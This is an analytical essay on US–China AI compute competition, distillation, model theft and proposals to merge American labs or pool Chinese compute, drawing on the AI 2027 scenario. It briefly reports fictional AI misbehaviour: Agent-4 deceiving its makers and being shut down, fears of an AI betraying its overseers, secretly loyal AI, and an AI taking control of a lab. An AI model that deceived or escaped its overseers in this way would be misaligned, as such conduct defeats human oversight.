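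The gap may soon widen. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind as the United States restricts chips and tries to stop the copying of its models. The leading American companies are much closer together. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. That two-point difference equals less than two months of progress at the recent rate.

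A seven-month lag is surprisingly short for a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute. If the frontier's compute triples every year and its algorithms improve threefold, its effective compute grows ninefold a year and takes about 13 months to grow tenfold. If its algorithms improve tenfold a year instead, tenfold growth in effective compute takes eight months. A follower with equally good algorithms and a tenth of the compute should therefore be 8 to 13 months behind. The Chinese developers' lag is slightly shorter, which suggests that the American leaders have kept few of their algorithmic advantages to themselves.

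### How an edge leaks

Algorithms used to spread mainly through publication. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) note that OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training in detail in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. They expected the leading companies' discoveries to spread mainly through people changing jobs, with some leaks and independent rediscovery.

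Staff moves don't necessarily help the follower, because a richer company can hire away the people who made a smaller rival efficient. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs, and Epoch AI finds that most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

A follower can also learn a lot just from knowing that something works. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, some using several times less compute. But leaders can copy followers too, especially when followers publish their models.

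In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek trained several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen series on the outputs of its R1 model. R1 scored 72% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 34%. Epoch AI thinks distillation can make a developer's compute go several times further across a broad range of tasks, and much further on a few narrow ones.

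Distillation doesn't take much text. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1, and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. But the follower still has to do much of its own reinforcement learning, and it can only distill a model that it can use, so a leader could prevent this entirely by keeping its best model in-house.

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model, without the losses of distillation. They don't get the leader's training methods, data or staff, so they may be able to run the model but not improve it as quickly as the leader can. Methods are often easier to steal, since a researcher may be able to explain an important idea in a few sentences, but they are useful only to someone with enough chips. In *AI 2027*, Russian spies regularly steal American companies' algorithmic secrets, but Russia gains little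 from them because it has no major AI project.

### Who gains most when efficiency spreads

Even if every improvement spreads immediately, the largest developers benefit. Pilz and colleagues separate two effects of better algorithms and cheaper chips. The access effect lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more people can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect raises the level that developers can reach with a given budget, including those with the biggest budgets.

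Suppose one developer has 100 units of compute, another has 1, and some dangerous capability takes 1,000 units of effective compute. When both developers' algorithms become ten times as efficient, the large developer gets the capability and the small one has only 10 units of effective compute. After two more tenfold improvements, the small developer gets it too, but by then the large one has 100,000 units, still a hundred times as much.

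The large developer's advantage shrinks if performance has a ceiling. If nothing useful lies beyond 1,000 units, the small developer has caught up. Such a ceiling could be dangerous in areas that favor attackers. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very good protein model might not quickly find a cure for a toxin designed with a slightly worse one. In a direct contest, though, even a slight lead can matter a great deal, because only the winner gains anything.

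Research since 2023 has mostly supported this argument but changed some of the details. The Transformer comparison suggests some improvements are worth more to large developers than to small ones, so the performance effect may be stronger than in the simple model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Google DeepMind funded, estimated faster algorithmic progress than most earlier work did, so both effects may happen sooner.

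Distillation, by contrast, can help developers who are behind. Pilz and colleagues treated selling access to a model as a way to share it while keeping control, but a customer who trains a competing model on its answers escapes much of that control. This may be one reason the Chinese lag hasn't grown steadily. Epoch AI suggests a simpler reason, that the overall compute gap between Chinese and American developers probably hasn't changed much either.

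### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on the competition between the United States and China, argues that Chinese developers have stayed close to American ones because they have talented staff, get American chips through loopholes in export controls, and distill American models on a large scale. Anthropic calls algorithmic improvements "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it", because finding them takes experiments that use compute. It thinks that closing the loopholes and stopping distillation could give the United States and its allies a lead of 12 to 24 months.

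Anthropic has an interest in this argument. Chinese companies compete with it at lower prices, it has accused three of them of distilling Claude, and the essay asks the government to restrict them further. Anthropic's evidence about distillation comes partly from its own records, which outsiders can't easily check.

Epoch AI supported the central point in an independent assessment a month earlier, when it concluded that a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't make up the whole difference by inventing, copying and distilling, though distillation could close a good part of it. Tang Jie, the head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, has said that the gap may actually be widening.

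The importance of distillation is more doubtful. *Kimi K3*, an analysis in the AI newsletter Interconnects, argues that distillation from closed American models contributed at most a relatively small amount to that model. It attributes the result to Moonshot's skill at improving data, algorithms and training environments with far fewer resources than its American competitors. If that's right, Anthropic has underestimated the first of its three reasons.

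By a rough calculation, losing distillation would set Chinese developers back about 6 months if algorithms improve tenfold a year, and 12 months if they improve threefold. This assumes distillation makes their compute three times as effective. Added to a lag of seven or eight months, the setback would put them 13 to 20 months behind, well within Anthropic's range, though new chips would help them recover sooner. If distillation contributes only 20%, losing it would set them back one or two months, and Anthropic's lead would have to come almost entirely from restricting chips.

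### A stolen model with half the chips

When China steals Agent-2 in *AI 2027*, DeepCent gets a model that can triple the pace of algorithmic progress, without having paid to train it. Six months later, DeepCent is still progressing only half as fast as OpenBrain, supposedly because it is short of compute.

In the growth model, half the compute explains half the pace by itself only if λ is 1. But DeepCent's group of companies uses only about half of China's chips in mid-2026, slightly less in fact, and doesn't get nearly all of them until August 2027. If DeepCent had only half of China's 10%, it would have a quarter of OpenBrain's compute and, with λ at 0.5, exactly half its pace. That could explain DeepCent's slow pace in the spring, but not in August.

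By August the stolen model is also out of date. OpenBrain has had Agent-3 since March, and DeepCent's AI speeds up research in August only as much as OpenBrain's did in June. So the scenario is right that the thief would fall behind again, but much of the effect of the compute shortage is indirect, because DeepCent can't build successors to the stolen model as quickly as OpenBrain does.

A thief with more chips than its victim would be in a much better position. Suppose a state with 40% of the world's compute stole the best model of a project with 20%. If λ is 0.5, the state would improve the model about 1.4 times as fast as its victim once it had the model running, and it could run twice as many copies. Theft removes the leader's algorithmic advantage, and the race then depends on compute, so a small project with much better algorithms has more to lose from theft than a large one.

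### Secrecy and the share a project needs

The longer a leader can keep its discoveries secret, the smaller the share of compute it needs. Suppose everyone's algorithms improve at the same rate, but rivals take some months to find or copy each of the leader's ideas. The leader's edge is then:

edge = (yearly improvement)^(delay in years)

To have as much effective compute as everyone else combined, it needs this share of the world's compute:

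share = 1 ÷ (1 + edge)

| Delay before rivals have an idea | Share needed if algorithms improve 3-fold a year | Share needed if they improve 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 3 months | 43% | 36% |
| 6 months | 37% | 24% |
| 12 months | 25% | 9% |

With a fourfold edge in algorithms, a company would need exactly 20% of the world's AI compute to match all the others combined, the same share OpenBrain has in August 2027. It could gain that edge by keeping its ideas secret for about 7 months at the faster rate of progress, or 15 months at the slower one. But matching the others wouldn't be enough to dominate them, and the comparison matters only if they pool their compute.

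Leaks push the required share back toward 50%. The share can exceed 50% if the leader's discoveries spread and its rivals' don't. A leader whose rivals had algorithms twice as efficient as its own would need 67%.

AI that speeds up research would make each month of secrecy more valuable. If the leader and its rivals were all making a year's progress every month, a one-month lead would give the same advantage as a one-year lead does now. At that pace, a single stolen model or departing researcher could raise the share of compute the leader needs from 9% or 25% to nearly 50%.

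## How much compute would a merged US project gain?

Merging the leading American AI developers would probably give the combined project 30% to 65% of the world's AI compute. That is 2.5 to 5 times what the largest developer would have alone, an increase that developer would need roughly 8 to 14 months to achieve at recent growth rates. The project couldn't use all of it for research, because it would still have customers to serve and would inherit several kinds of chips in many places.

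### The merger in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* describes a US government plan that would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%. Officials first discuss nationalizing OpenBrain in February 2027, when its newest model is almost as good at hacking as the best humans. The president settles for stricter security after his advisers, who are tech industry leaders, tell him nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". By August, the White House has a contingency plan. If China threatens to catch up, the government could use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for mobilizing industry, to take the data centers of OpenBrain's American competitors and give them to OpenBrain.

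The government carries out the merger only in the story's more hopeful ending. By November, OpenBrain has shut down Agent-4 for deceiving its makers and replaced it with Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read. Agent-4 could make AI research 70 times faster, but Safer-1 makes it only 20 times faster, so OpenBrain needs another way to stay ahead of China. The president uses the Act to close the AGI projects of the five largest trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This gives OpenBrain 50% of the world's AI compute, as planned.

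The extra chips make up for only part of the research speed OpenBrain lost by switching from Agent-4 to Safer-1, which cut the speedup from AI by a factor of 3.5. In the earlier growth model, 2.5 times the compute makes research about 1.6 times as fast if λ is 0.5, and 2.5 times as fast if λ is 1.

The merger depends on the competitors' cooperation. In *AI 2027*, their leaders don't sue, and they accept token payments for their compute. In return, they and many of their staff join OpenBrain under a new leadership structure. Dean expects the world to have about 80 million H100e around then, so the extra 30% of the world's compute that OpenBrain gains is about 24 million H100e. At his 2027 cost of $15,000 each, the full price would be about $360 billion.

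### Adding up the developers

Dean's supplement suggests that the merged project could have more than 50%. For the end of 2027, he gives OpenAI 20% of the world's compute, Google's AGI effort 16%, xAI 12%, Anthropic 11% and Meta's AGI effort 6%:

20% + 16% + 12% + 11% + 6% = 65%

The four trailing developers have 45% between them. OpenBrain would need two thirds of that to reach 50%, which fits the story, where they sell "most" of their compute. The story has five trailing companies rather than four, so the fifth would have to be one of the smaller American users, which have 11% in total.

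The same sum for the end of 2025 gives 6.1 million H100e, or 38% to 47% of the compute then operating. Merging all five developers would have given OpenAI 3.5 times the compute it had. If OpenAI had received only two thirds of the others' compute, as in *AI 2027*, it would have had 29% to 36% of the total operating compute.

To get much more than that, the government would have had to take chips from the cloud companies' other customers too. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle owned about 71% of the AI compute sold by then. That share is a rough upper limit for an American project, because many of those chips were doing other work and some were abroad.

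### How big could a national project get?

In the Epoch AI study *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) consider a project that the US government starts with public money and private developers' pooled compute. Its spending reaches the same share of US output as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program did at its peak. The Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4% of output, or about $122 billion a year today. NASA's budget during Apollo peaked at 0.8%, or about $244 billion.

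Berg and Ho calculate what three years of Apollo-sized spending would buy. They assume that 80% of the money goes on hardware and that a dollar buys 30% more processing speed each year. The three budgets together then buy as much as $779 billion would at the first year's prices:

0.8 × $244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) ≈ $779 billion

An H100 provides about 2.2 × 10^10 operations a second for each dollar of its price, or twice that with 8-bit arithmetic. A training run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, and Berg and Ho assume that the chips achieve 40% of their peak speed:

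779 × 10^9 × 4.4 × 10^10 × 8.64 × 10^6 × 0.4 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 operations

Berg and Ho check this against a forecast of Nvidia's sales. American companies already had about $99 billion worth of AI hardware, and would spend another $230 billion a year on average if the trend continued. The US would then have about 27 million H100e by the end of 2027. They estimate that these chips could perform 3 × 10^29 operations in 100 days, though the speed and utilization from their budget calculation would put the figure at a little under 2 × 10^29.

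Their main estimate is a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and 500 times that of the largest training run before the study. They think this would put the United States about two years ahead of the existing trend.

The budget and the sales forecast give similar results because private companies were already on course to spend about as much as an Apollo-sized program would. Most of the speedup would therefore come from pooling the country's chips in one project. By 2026, worldwide AI investment was approaching $1 trillion a year, four times the Apollo budget, so public money would now make even less difference.

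Pooling alone would multiply the largest project's compute by four to five, according to Berg and Ho. They equate this to about a year of scaling, since the compute in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. The same conversion works for the other mergers:

months gained = 12 × ln(increase in compute) ÷ ln(4)

| Merger | Increase in the leader's compute | Months gained |
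|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, story | 2.5-fold | 8 |
| Five developers in Dean's forecast, end of 2027 | 3.3-fold | 10 |
| Five developers at the end of 2025 | 3.5-fold | 11 |
| Berg and Ho | 4- to 5-fold | 12–14 |

The 27 million H100e would be 27% of the 100 million that Dean expects at the end of 2027, far less than OpenBrain's 50%. But 27 million now looks like an underestimate. The five largest American owners had about 14 million at the end of 2025. If their compute grew 2.6-fold in 2026, at the same rate as the world's, they would have 37 million by the end of 2026, a year before Berg and Ho's date. Berg and Ho also left out Google's TPUs, which made up about a quarter of AI computing capacity in mid-2024.

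### Finding the electricity

Berg and Ho estimate that 27 million H100e would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average demand of 5.7 gigawatts. They consider the hardest case, with every chip at one site. American power companies already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired plants in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to put the project's orders first. The government could also enlarge data centers under construction in Abilene, Texas, or Homer City, Pennsylvania. Expanding either site to 7.4 gigawatts would take about 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's.

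This estimate is probably too low because it allows only 274 watts for each H100e, whereas Nvidia's GB200 draws about 830, including its share of the server's power. Berg and Ho reasonably assume that chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, but they also seem to scale power down to match the chips' 40% utilization. A chip that achieves 40% of its peak arithmetic speed can still draw most of its full power. At the 550 watts per H100e that Dean forecasts for 2027, the project would need about 15 gigawatts.

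Finding 15 gigawatts at one site would be much harder. If the merged project left the chips where they were, it would already have the power, but it would have to split its largest training runs among distant data centers.

Berg and Ho neither recommend nor predict a national project. They assume that it has plenty of money and political support, and acknowledge that its demand for chips could raise prices. A war over Taiwan could both prompt the government to start the project and cut off its supply of chips. The project might also take longer than an estimate based on compute alone, because developers test their methods in smaller runs before a very large one. Training OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for example, took more time and much more human effort than expected.

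### What a merger would lose

Serving customers would be the largest competing use of the merged project's chips. It took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 and perhaps 40% of Anthropic's. If it took half of the five developers' 6.1 million H100e, the project would have about 3 million left for research and training. OpenAI alone had about 0.9 million for research and training, so merging would have given its researchers 3.5 times as much. If the project stopped serving customers, its compute for research and training would double, but the government would have to replace the lost revenue, about $17 billion a quarter from Anthropic's customers alone.

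The merged companies would no longer have to train five separate flagship models, but this would save relatively little compute, since final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Ending duplicate experiments could save more.

The chips don't all work together easily. Google DeepMind relies on TPUs and Anthropic partly on Amazon's Trainium2, while OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia chips. If four fifths of DeepMind's compute and half of Anthropic's come from non-Nvidia chips, those chips provide about 30% of the pooled total. OpenAI's engineers would have to rewrite a lot of software to train a model on them. AI systems could do much of that work by the time of the merger in *AI 2027*, and the project could meanwhile use the chips to run DeepMind's and Anthropic's existing models.

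Scattered data centers are a problem mainly for large training runs, where thousands of chips constantly exchange results. Small experiments and copies of an AI researcher can run almost anywhere. Dean expects that by late 2027 the leading company will use more compute for experiments than for training runs, so a late merger could make good use of scattered chips.

The project also has to be able to protect those places. In *AI 2027*, some American chips stay outside the merger for this reason. A government that insisted on military-grade security everywhere would get fewer usable chips, at least at first.

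Delay caused by the merger could matter more than any of this. Suppose a project needs another 12 months of research at its current pace, and a merger would give it 2.5 times the compute. If λ is 0.5, the remaining research would take 7.6 months, so the merger helps only if it delays the work by less than 4.4 months. If λ is 1, the limit is 7.2 months. With only three months of research left, the limits would be 1.1 and 1.8 months. A merger is therefore easiest to justify early, when most officials would not yet see a need for it.

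The Manhattan Project started slowly. Aschenbrenner notes that Albert Einstein warned the president about atomic bombs in 1939, but the United States didn't begin a full-scale effort until December 1941. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had drafted Einstein's letter, thought slow-moving officials had delayed the project by at least a year.

A single project might also try fewer ideas. If five developers work on different approaches and each has a 20% chance of a breakthrough in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. One large project could fund all five approaches, but its managers might drop the unusual ones, with no competitor to prove them wrong. But separate companies tend to hide what they learn from each other. xAI's Grok 4 took far more compute to train than OpenAI's slightly better GPT-5, so a merged project that used OpenAI's methods on xAI's chips could gain more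 than it would from the extra chips alone.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. The president can use it to make companies fill national defense orders before any others and to direct how they allocate materials, services and facilities. The government can also lend companies money, buy their products in advance and require them to provide information.

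Farber (2026), in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, thinks the Act contemplates fairly heavy-handed economic control, as one might expect of a wartime law. Grabow (2026), in the libertarian Cato Institute essay *The Defense Production Act*, complains that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defense to subsidize industries they favor. The government invoked the Act over 100 times during the COVID pandemic. The Biden administration used it for a milder purpose in AI, requiring developers to tell the government the results of their safety tests (Boak 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*).

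Priority orders might be the simplest way to pool compute under the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so the government could order Microsoft, Amazon and Google to serve one project before their other customers. The cloud companies would still own the chips.

Taking the data centers outright would be harder to defend in court. The original Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. The power to allocate facilities might have a similar effect, though no president has used it to give one company's data centers to a competitor. So the competitors' agreement not to sue is one of the more important assumptions in *AI 2027*.

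Congress could also create a project without pooling anyone's chips. In November 2024, the top recommendation of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was that Congress "establish and fund" a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. If the government spent an Apollo-sized budget of $244 billion on new hardware, it could buy about 12 million H100e at Dean's 2026 cost of $20,000 each. That is 23% of the roughly 52 million the world may have at the end of 2026. It is also 38% of the chips added during the year, so the program would drive up prices and leave the existing developers short of chips.

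### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, an AI developer that had refused its terms. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. Officials told Amodei that if Anthropic kept its restrictions on military use, the government could invoke the Act and use the software anyway. They also threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk. According to Fortune (2026), the government reserves that label for firms from hostile countries, such as China's Huawei. Anthropic had until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to agree.

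The threat alarmed people who otherwise support the Act. The Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned, in a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026), that using the Act against American companies would destroy the bipartisan agreement that keeps it strong. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called the threatened retaliation unprecedented. The Pentagon's plans could start a huge legal fight with Anthropic, then worth $380 billion, according to Bloomberg's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026).

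On Friday the government chose the other punishment. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reports that President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk, barred military contractors from doing business with it, and gave it six months to hand its work over to another provider.

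The dispute was about how the military could use Claude, and the government never asked for Anthropic's compute. Still, the dispute makes the friendly merger in *AI 2027* harder to imagine. A company that would rather lose its government work than change its terms of use probably wouldn't give up its data centers for a token payment. Its leaders might be more willing if the government offered them a role in running the merged project, as it does in the story.

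In September, Phillips (2026) reported in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* that the Act was due to expire in December 2026. A president who wanted to merge the developers in 2027 would therefore need Congress to renew it or pass a new law. Trump argued that the Act and existing national security laws already gave him enough power over dangerous AI, but experts warned that nobody had tested such laws against the most advanced models. The president might therefore also have to defend an untested use of the law in court.

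### Should there be a single project?

Aschenbrenner expects the government to take charge of AI development by 2027 or 2028. In "IV. The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the leading labs will merge more or less voluntarily and that Congress will spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. The researchers might not become government employees. He suggests that the labs, the cloud companies and the government could form a joint venture, which would work with the Pentagon much as Boeing does. He presents this mainly as a forecast, but he also thinks the alternatives are worse.

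Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes the opposite, that merging the West's projects would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate too much power. The disagreement is about security, the race with China, and who could stop the project's leaders from abusing their position.

Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company can keep its models safe from Chinese intelligence. Protecting them would require intensive vetting, constant monitoring of staff and physically guarded data centers, and he thinks companies need the government for much of this. Forethought agrees that one project would be harder to steal from than several. But China would also try harder to steal from it, and perhaps sooner. Instead of merging the projects, the government could require strong security at every leading company and help them achieve it.

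A merged project would at least lose less from a theft. If λ is 0.5, China with 10% of the world's compute could improve a stolen model at 71% of the pace of a company with 20%, but at only 45% of the pace of a project with 50%.

Aschenbrenner argues that competing companies might rush through the most dangerous period, while a single project could use part of its lead to solve safety problems. Forethought accepts that a larger lead would make it easier to slow down, but isn't sure that a merger would produce one. Bureaucracy could slow the American effort, and China could respond by speeding up its own or by blockading Taiwan. A government that had merged its companies to beat China might also find it politically harder to pause. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has already slowed down before the merger, so the story doesn't show whether a project created to win a race would slow down.

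Both sides worry that a few people could seize power. Aschenbrenner thinks the head of a private lab with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. He would rather rely on the courts, the Constitution and generals who refuse illegal orders, since these have restrained the American military for a long time. He points out that nobody tries to limit the government's nuclear might by giving private companies their own nuclear weapons.

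Forethought thinks competing companies would provide a better check. Their experts could recognize and expose misconduct at another lab, including attempts to make its AI secretly loyal to a few people. Competition also pushes companies to sell good AI to everyone else, which leaves the rest of society less helpless. A single project could imitate some of this by letting many firms adapt and sell its models, but its leaders could end this whenever they liked, whereas a company that stopped selling good products would lose customers to its competitors.

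In *AI 2027*, a committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president, oversees OpenBrain after the merger. The whole committee must approve changes to the AI's basic instructions, and every member can read the others' conversations with the AI. Some members have fantasized about taking over the world, but they fear that their allies or the AI would betray them. These checks make it difficult for one member to plot alone but do much less to stop the committee from acting together.

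Concentrating compute in one project makes this problem worse. Before the merger, a person or AI that took control of OpenBrain would have 20% of the world's compute, and its American competitors would have another 30% in chips that the government could readily pool. Afterward, the same takeover would give them all 50%, and no American developer would have enough chips left to catch up. Forethought thinks it is feasible to regulate several separate companies instead. They could meet common security rules and keep their own data centers, but the leader would then have to compete with China using its original 20%.

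## What would China gain by pooling its compute?

Pooling would probably give China's leading AI project four to ten times as much compute. At the end of 2025, that might have been enough to match OpenAI. By the end of 2026, it probably won't be, because American companies are adding chips much faster than Chinese companies are.

### DeepCent and the Centralized Development Zone

In the *AI 2027* scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, spread over many companies. Its leader then starts to nationalize AI research. Companies have to share information immediately, and over the next year the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent and pool their algorithms, data and chips. The government creates a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with an enormous data center and secure housing for the researchers. The collective already uses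 almost half of China's AI compute, and over 80% of new chips go to the zone.

When the total is growing fast, a government can concentrate compute without moving any old chips. Suppose China's stock grows by a factor *g*, and a fraction *f* of the new chips goes to a zone that starts with none:

zone's share of China's compute = *f* × (1 − 1 ÷ *g*)

With *f* at 80% and Dean's growth rate of 2.25 times a year, the zone would have 33% of China's compute after eight months and 49% after 14. In *AI 2027*, the zone has 40% by February 2027 and more than half by August. The story's figures are consistent with these assumptions if the zone already had about a tenth of China's compute in mid-2026.

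A single Chinese project would gain a lot from pooling. Dean estimates that all Chinese work on AGI used about 3% of the world's compute at the end of 2024, and the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, a reply to critics of the scenario, says that DeepSeek "barely has 1%". The national project ends up with 10% or more. If OpenBrain has 20%, then in the growth model with λ at 0.5, a company with 1% would improve at 22% of OpenBrain's pace, and a project with 10% would improve at 71% of it.

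*AI 2027* describes centralization as China's only advantage in August 2027. American companies together have seven times as much compute as China, but OpenBrain can use less than a third of it, so it has only twice as much as China's DeepCent. The advantage lasts only as long as the American companies don't pool their compute.

China might also have an advantage in talent, since it graduates twice as many PhDs in science and engineering as America. The AI Futures Project doubts that even four times the talent would matter much, because in its takeoff model 1,000 times as many researchers make progress only 25 times faster. This seems too dismissive. If each doubling of researchers sped up progress by the same factor, that result would imply that four times the researchers could make progress up to 1.9 times as fast, enough to make up for half the compute if λ is 0.5. But the advantage would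 fade as AI took over the research.

### The gain if China has 5% rather than 12%

*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps more than 1,000 Chinese data centers belonging to over 60 operators. The largest tenant leases about a fifth of the country's capacity. That figure covers data centers of every kind, so it's only a rough guide to who uses the AI chips.

If the largest Chinese user has a fifth of the country's AI compute and a national project gets 90%, pooling multiplies the largest project's compute by 4.5, whatever China's total is. If China has 12% of the world's AI compute, its largest project's share of the world total would go from 2.4% to 10.8%. If China has 5%, the share would go from 1% to 4.5%. Either way, the project's research would be about 2.1 times as fast if λ is 0.5.

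China's total compute determines whether the pooled project could catch up with the leader. In the table below, the leader is OpenBrain in the first row and OpenAI in the others. OpenAI has 8.7% of all chips sold by the end of 2025.

| What counts as China's compute | China's share | Pooled project's share | Compute relative to the leader's | Pace relative to the leader's, if λ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
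| *AI 2027*, August 2027 | 10% | About 10% | 0.5 times | 71% |
| End of 2025, including rented compute | 14% | 12.6% | 1.4 times | 120% |
| End of 2025, without rented compute | 9% | 8.1% | 0.9 times | 96% |
| End of 2025, without rented or smuggled chips | 5% | 4.5% | 0.5 times | 72% |

Pooling would therefore have helped China more at the end of 2025 than it does in the story, mainly because OpenAI had less than half of OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute. Even with 5% of that compute, a Chinese national project would have been no further behind OpenAI than DeepCent is behind OpenBrain.

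China's share also depends on the unit of measurement. According to the compute forecast for *Europe 2031*, the same ownership data put China's share at about 5% by processing speed and 11.5% by electrical power. Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work, so the scenario's 12% is closer to China's share of the power than to its share of the computing.

### Huawei's chips

China's share by processing speed is probably falling. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), a summary of an Epoch AI study, estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100e, and Nvidia's at 23 million H100e. It finds that Huawei's chips are three to four years behind Nvidia's, close to the three-year gap in *AI 2027*.

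The main shortage is high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies stockpiled over 10 million stacks of foreign memory before American export controls took effect in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects them to use it up in 2026. Half of Huawei's chips that year have slower memory instead, and Chinese factories can supply enough high-bandwidth memory for only about 240,000 chips. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

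Excluding rented compute, China had about 1.8 million H100e at the end of 2025. Huawei's 2026 output would bring that to 2.7 million, or 5% of the 52 million the world may have by the end of 2026. A project with 90% of China's chips would have 2.4 million, compared with 5.5 to 6.7 million for OpenAI. Smuggling, imports and other Chinese chipmakers would add to China's total, but China has few spare chips. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad.

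American export policy could affect China's compute supply more than Huawei can. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that if the United States allowed the export of three million Nvidia H200s in 2026, the chips would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. They would also roughly double China's share, to about 11%.

Chinese chips are also harder to use. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Pooling might help, since one large team could fix each software problem once instead of each company solving it separately.

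These estimates suggest that a fuller treatment of Chinese chipmakers would hardly have changed Dean's forecast for 2027. Critics had asked for one in *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, where another participant observed that Huawei had imported enough parts for about 1.1 million of its Ascend 910C chips. A single training system using all of them would match OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, as planned for mid-2026, but the participant thought Huawei would more likely sell the chips piecemeal.

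### Horinger

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, suggests that the participant was right. It is one of the largest AI data centers in China, but Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that it has used only 11% of the 910Cs sold. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it.

Cottier and Bye worked this out mostly from satellite images. The number and size of the cooling units on the roofs show roughly how much heat the buildings can get rid of, and therefore how much power the computers inside can use. They then estimated which chips Huawei had available when each building opened. The result is about 113,000 chips, or 81,000 H100e, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the compute at Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world.

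Nothing on the scale of the Centralized Development Zone in *AI 2027* seems to exist yet. Horinger has about 3% of the 2.7 million H100e that China may have at the end of 2026, while the fictional zone has 40% of China's compute two months later. That share of 2.7 million would be about 1.1 million H100e, roughly as much as Colossus 2. China therefore has enough chips for a site comparable to the world's largest, but they are spread across many places. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Horinger will reach only 141,000 H100e by early 2028.

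Horinger uses 170 megawatts of electricity, or about 2,100 watts per H100e, which is two and a half times as much as Nvidia's GB200. At that rate, a site of 1.1 million H100e would need about 2.3 gigawatts, so a nuclear power plant would be a sensible place to put it.

### Compute in other countries

A new US rule could cut off the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies had 14% of the world's compute including those chips and 9% without them. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in November 2026 that the rule requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

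Rented chips would be the hardest part of China's compute to pool, even without the rule. The Chinese government can't move a Malaysian company's servers to Tianwan or disconnect them from the internet. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent leaves out even Chinese sites that lack strong security. Rented chips could still run experiments whose results would reveal little if someone stole them.

The rule may be hard to enforce. ChinaTalk argues that the American government can't know how China uses compute unless it makes cloud companies identify their customers. A single national project might be easier to spot than dozens of separate companies, though it could rent compute through front companies.

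### Are Chinese developers pooling their compute?

The Chinese government is connecting data centers, but its public plans don't put them under one AI project. Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) reports that the government plans to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a network of computing hubs. State telecom companies would run most of them. In *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, James (2026) reports that 80% of the chips would be Chinese and that limited chip production could delay the network past its 2028 target.

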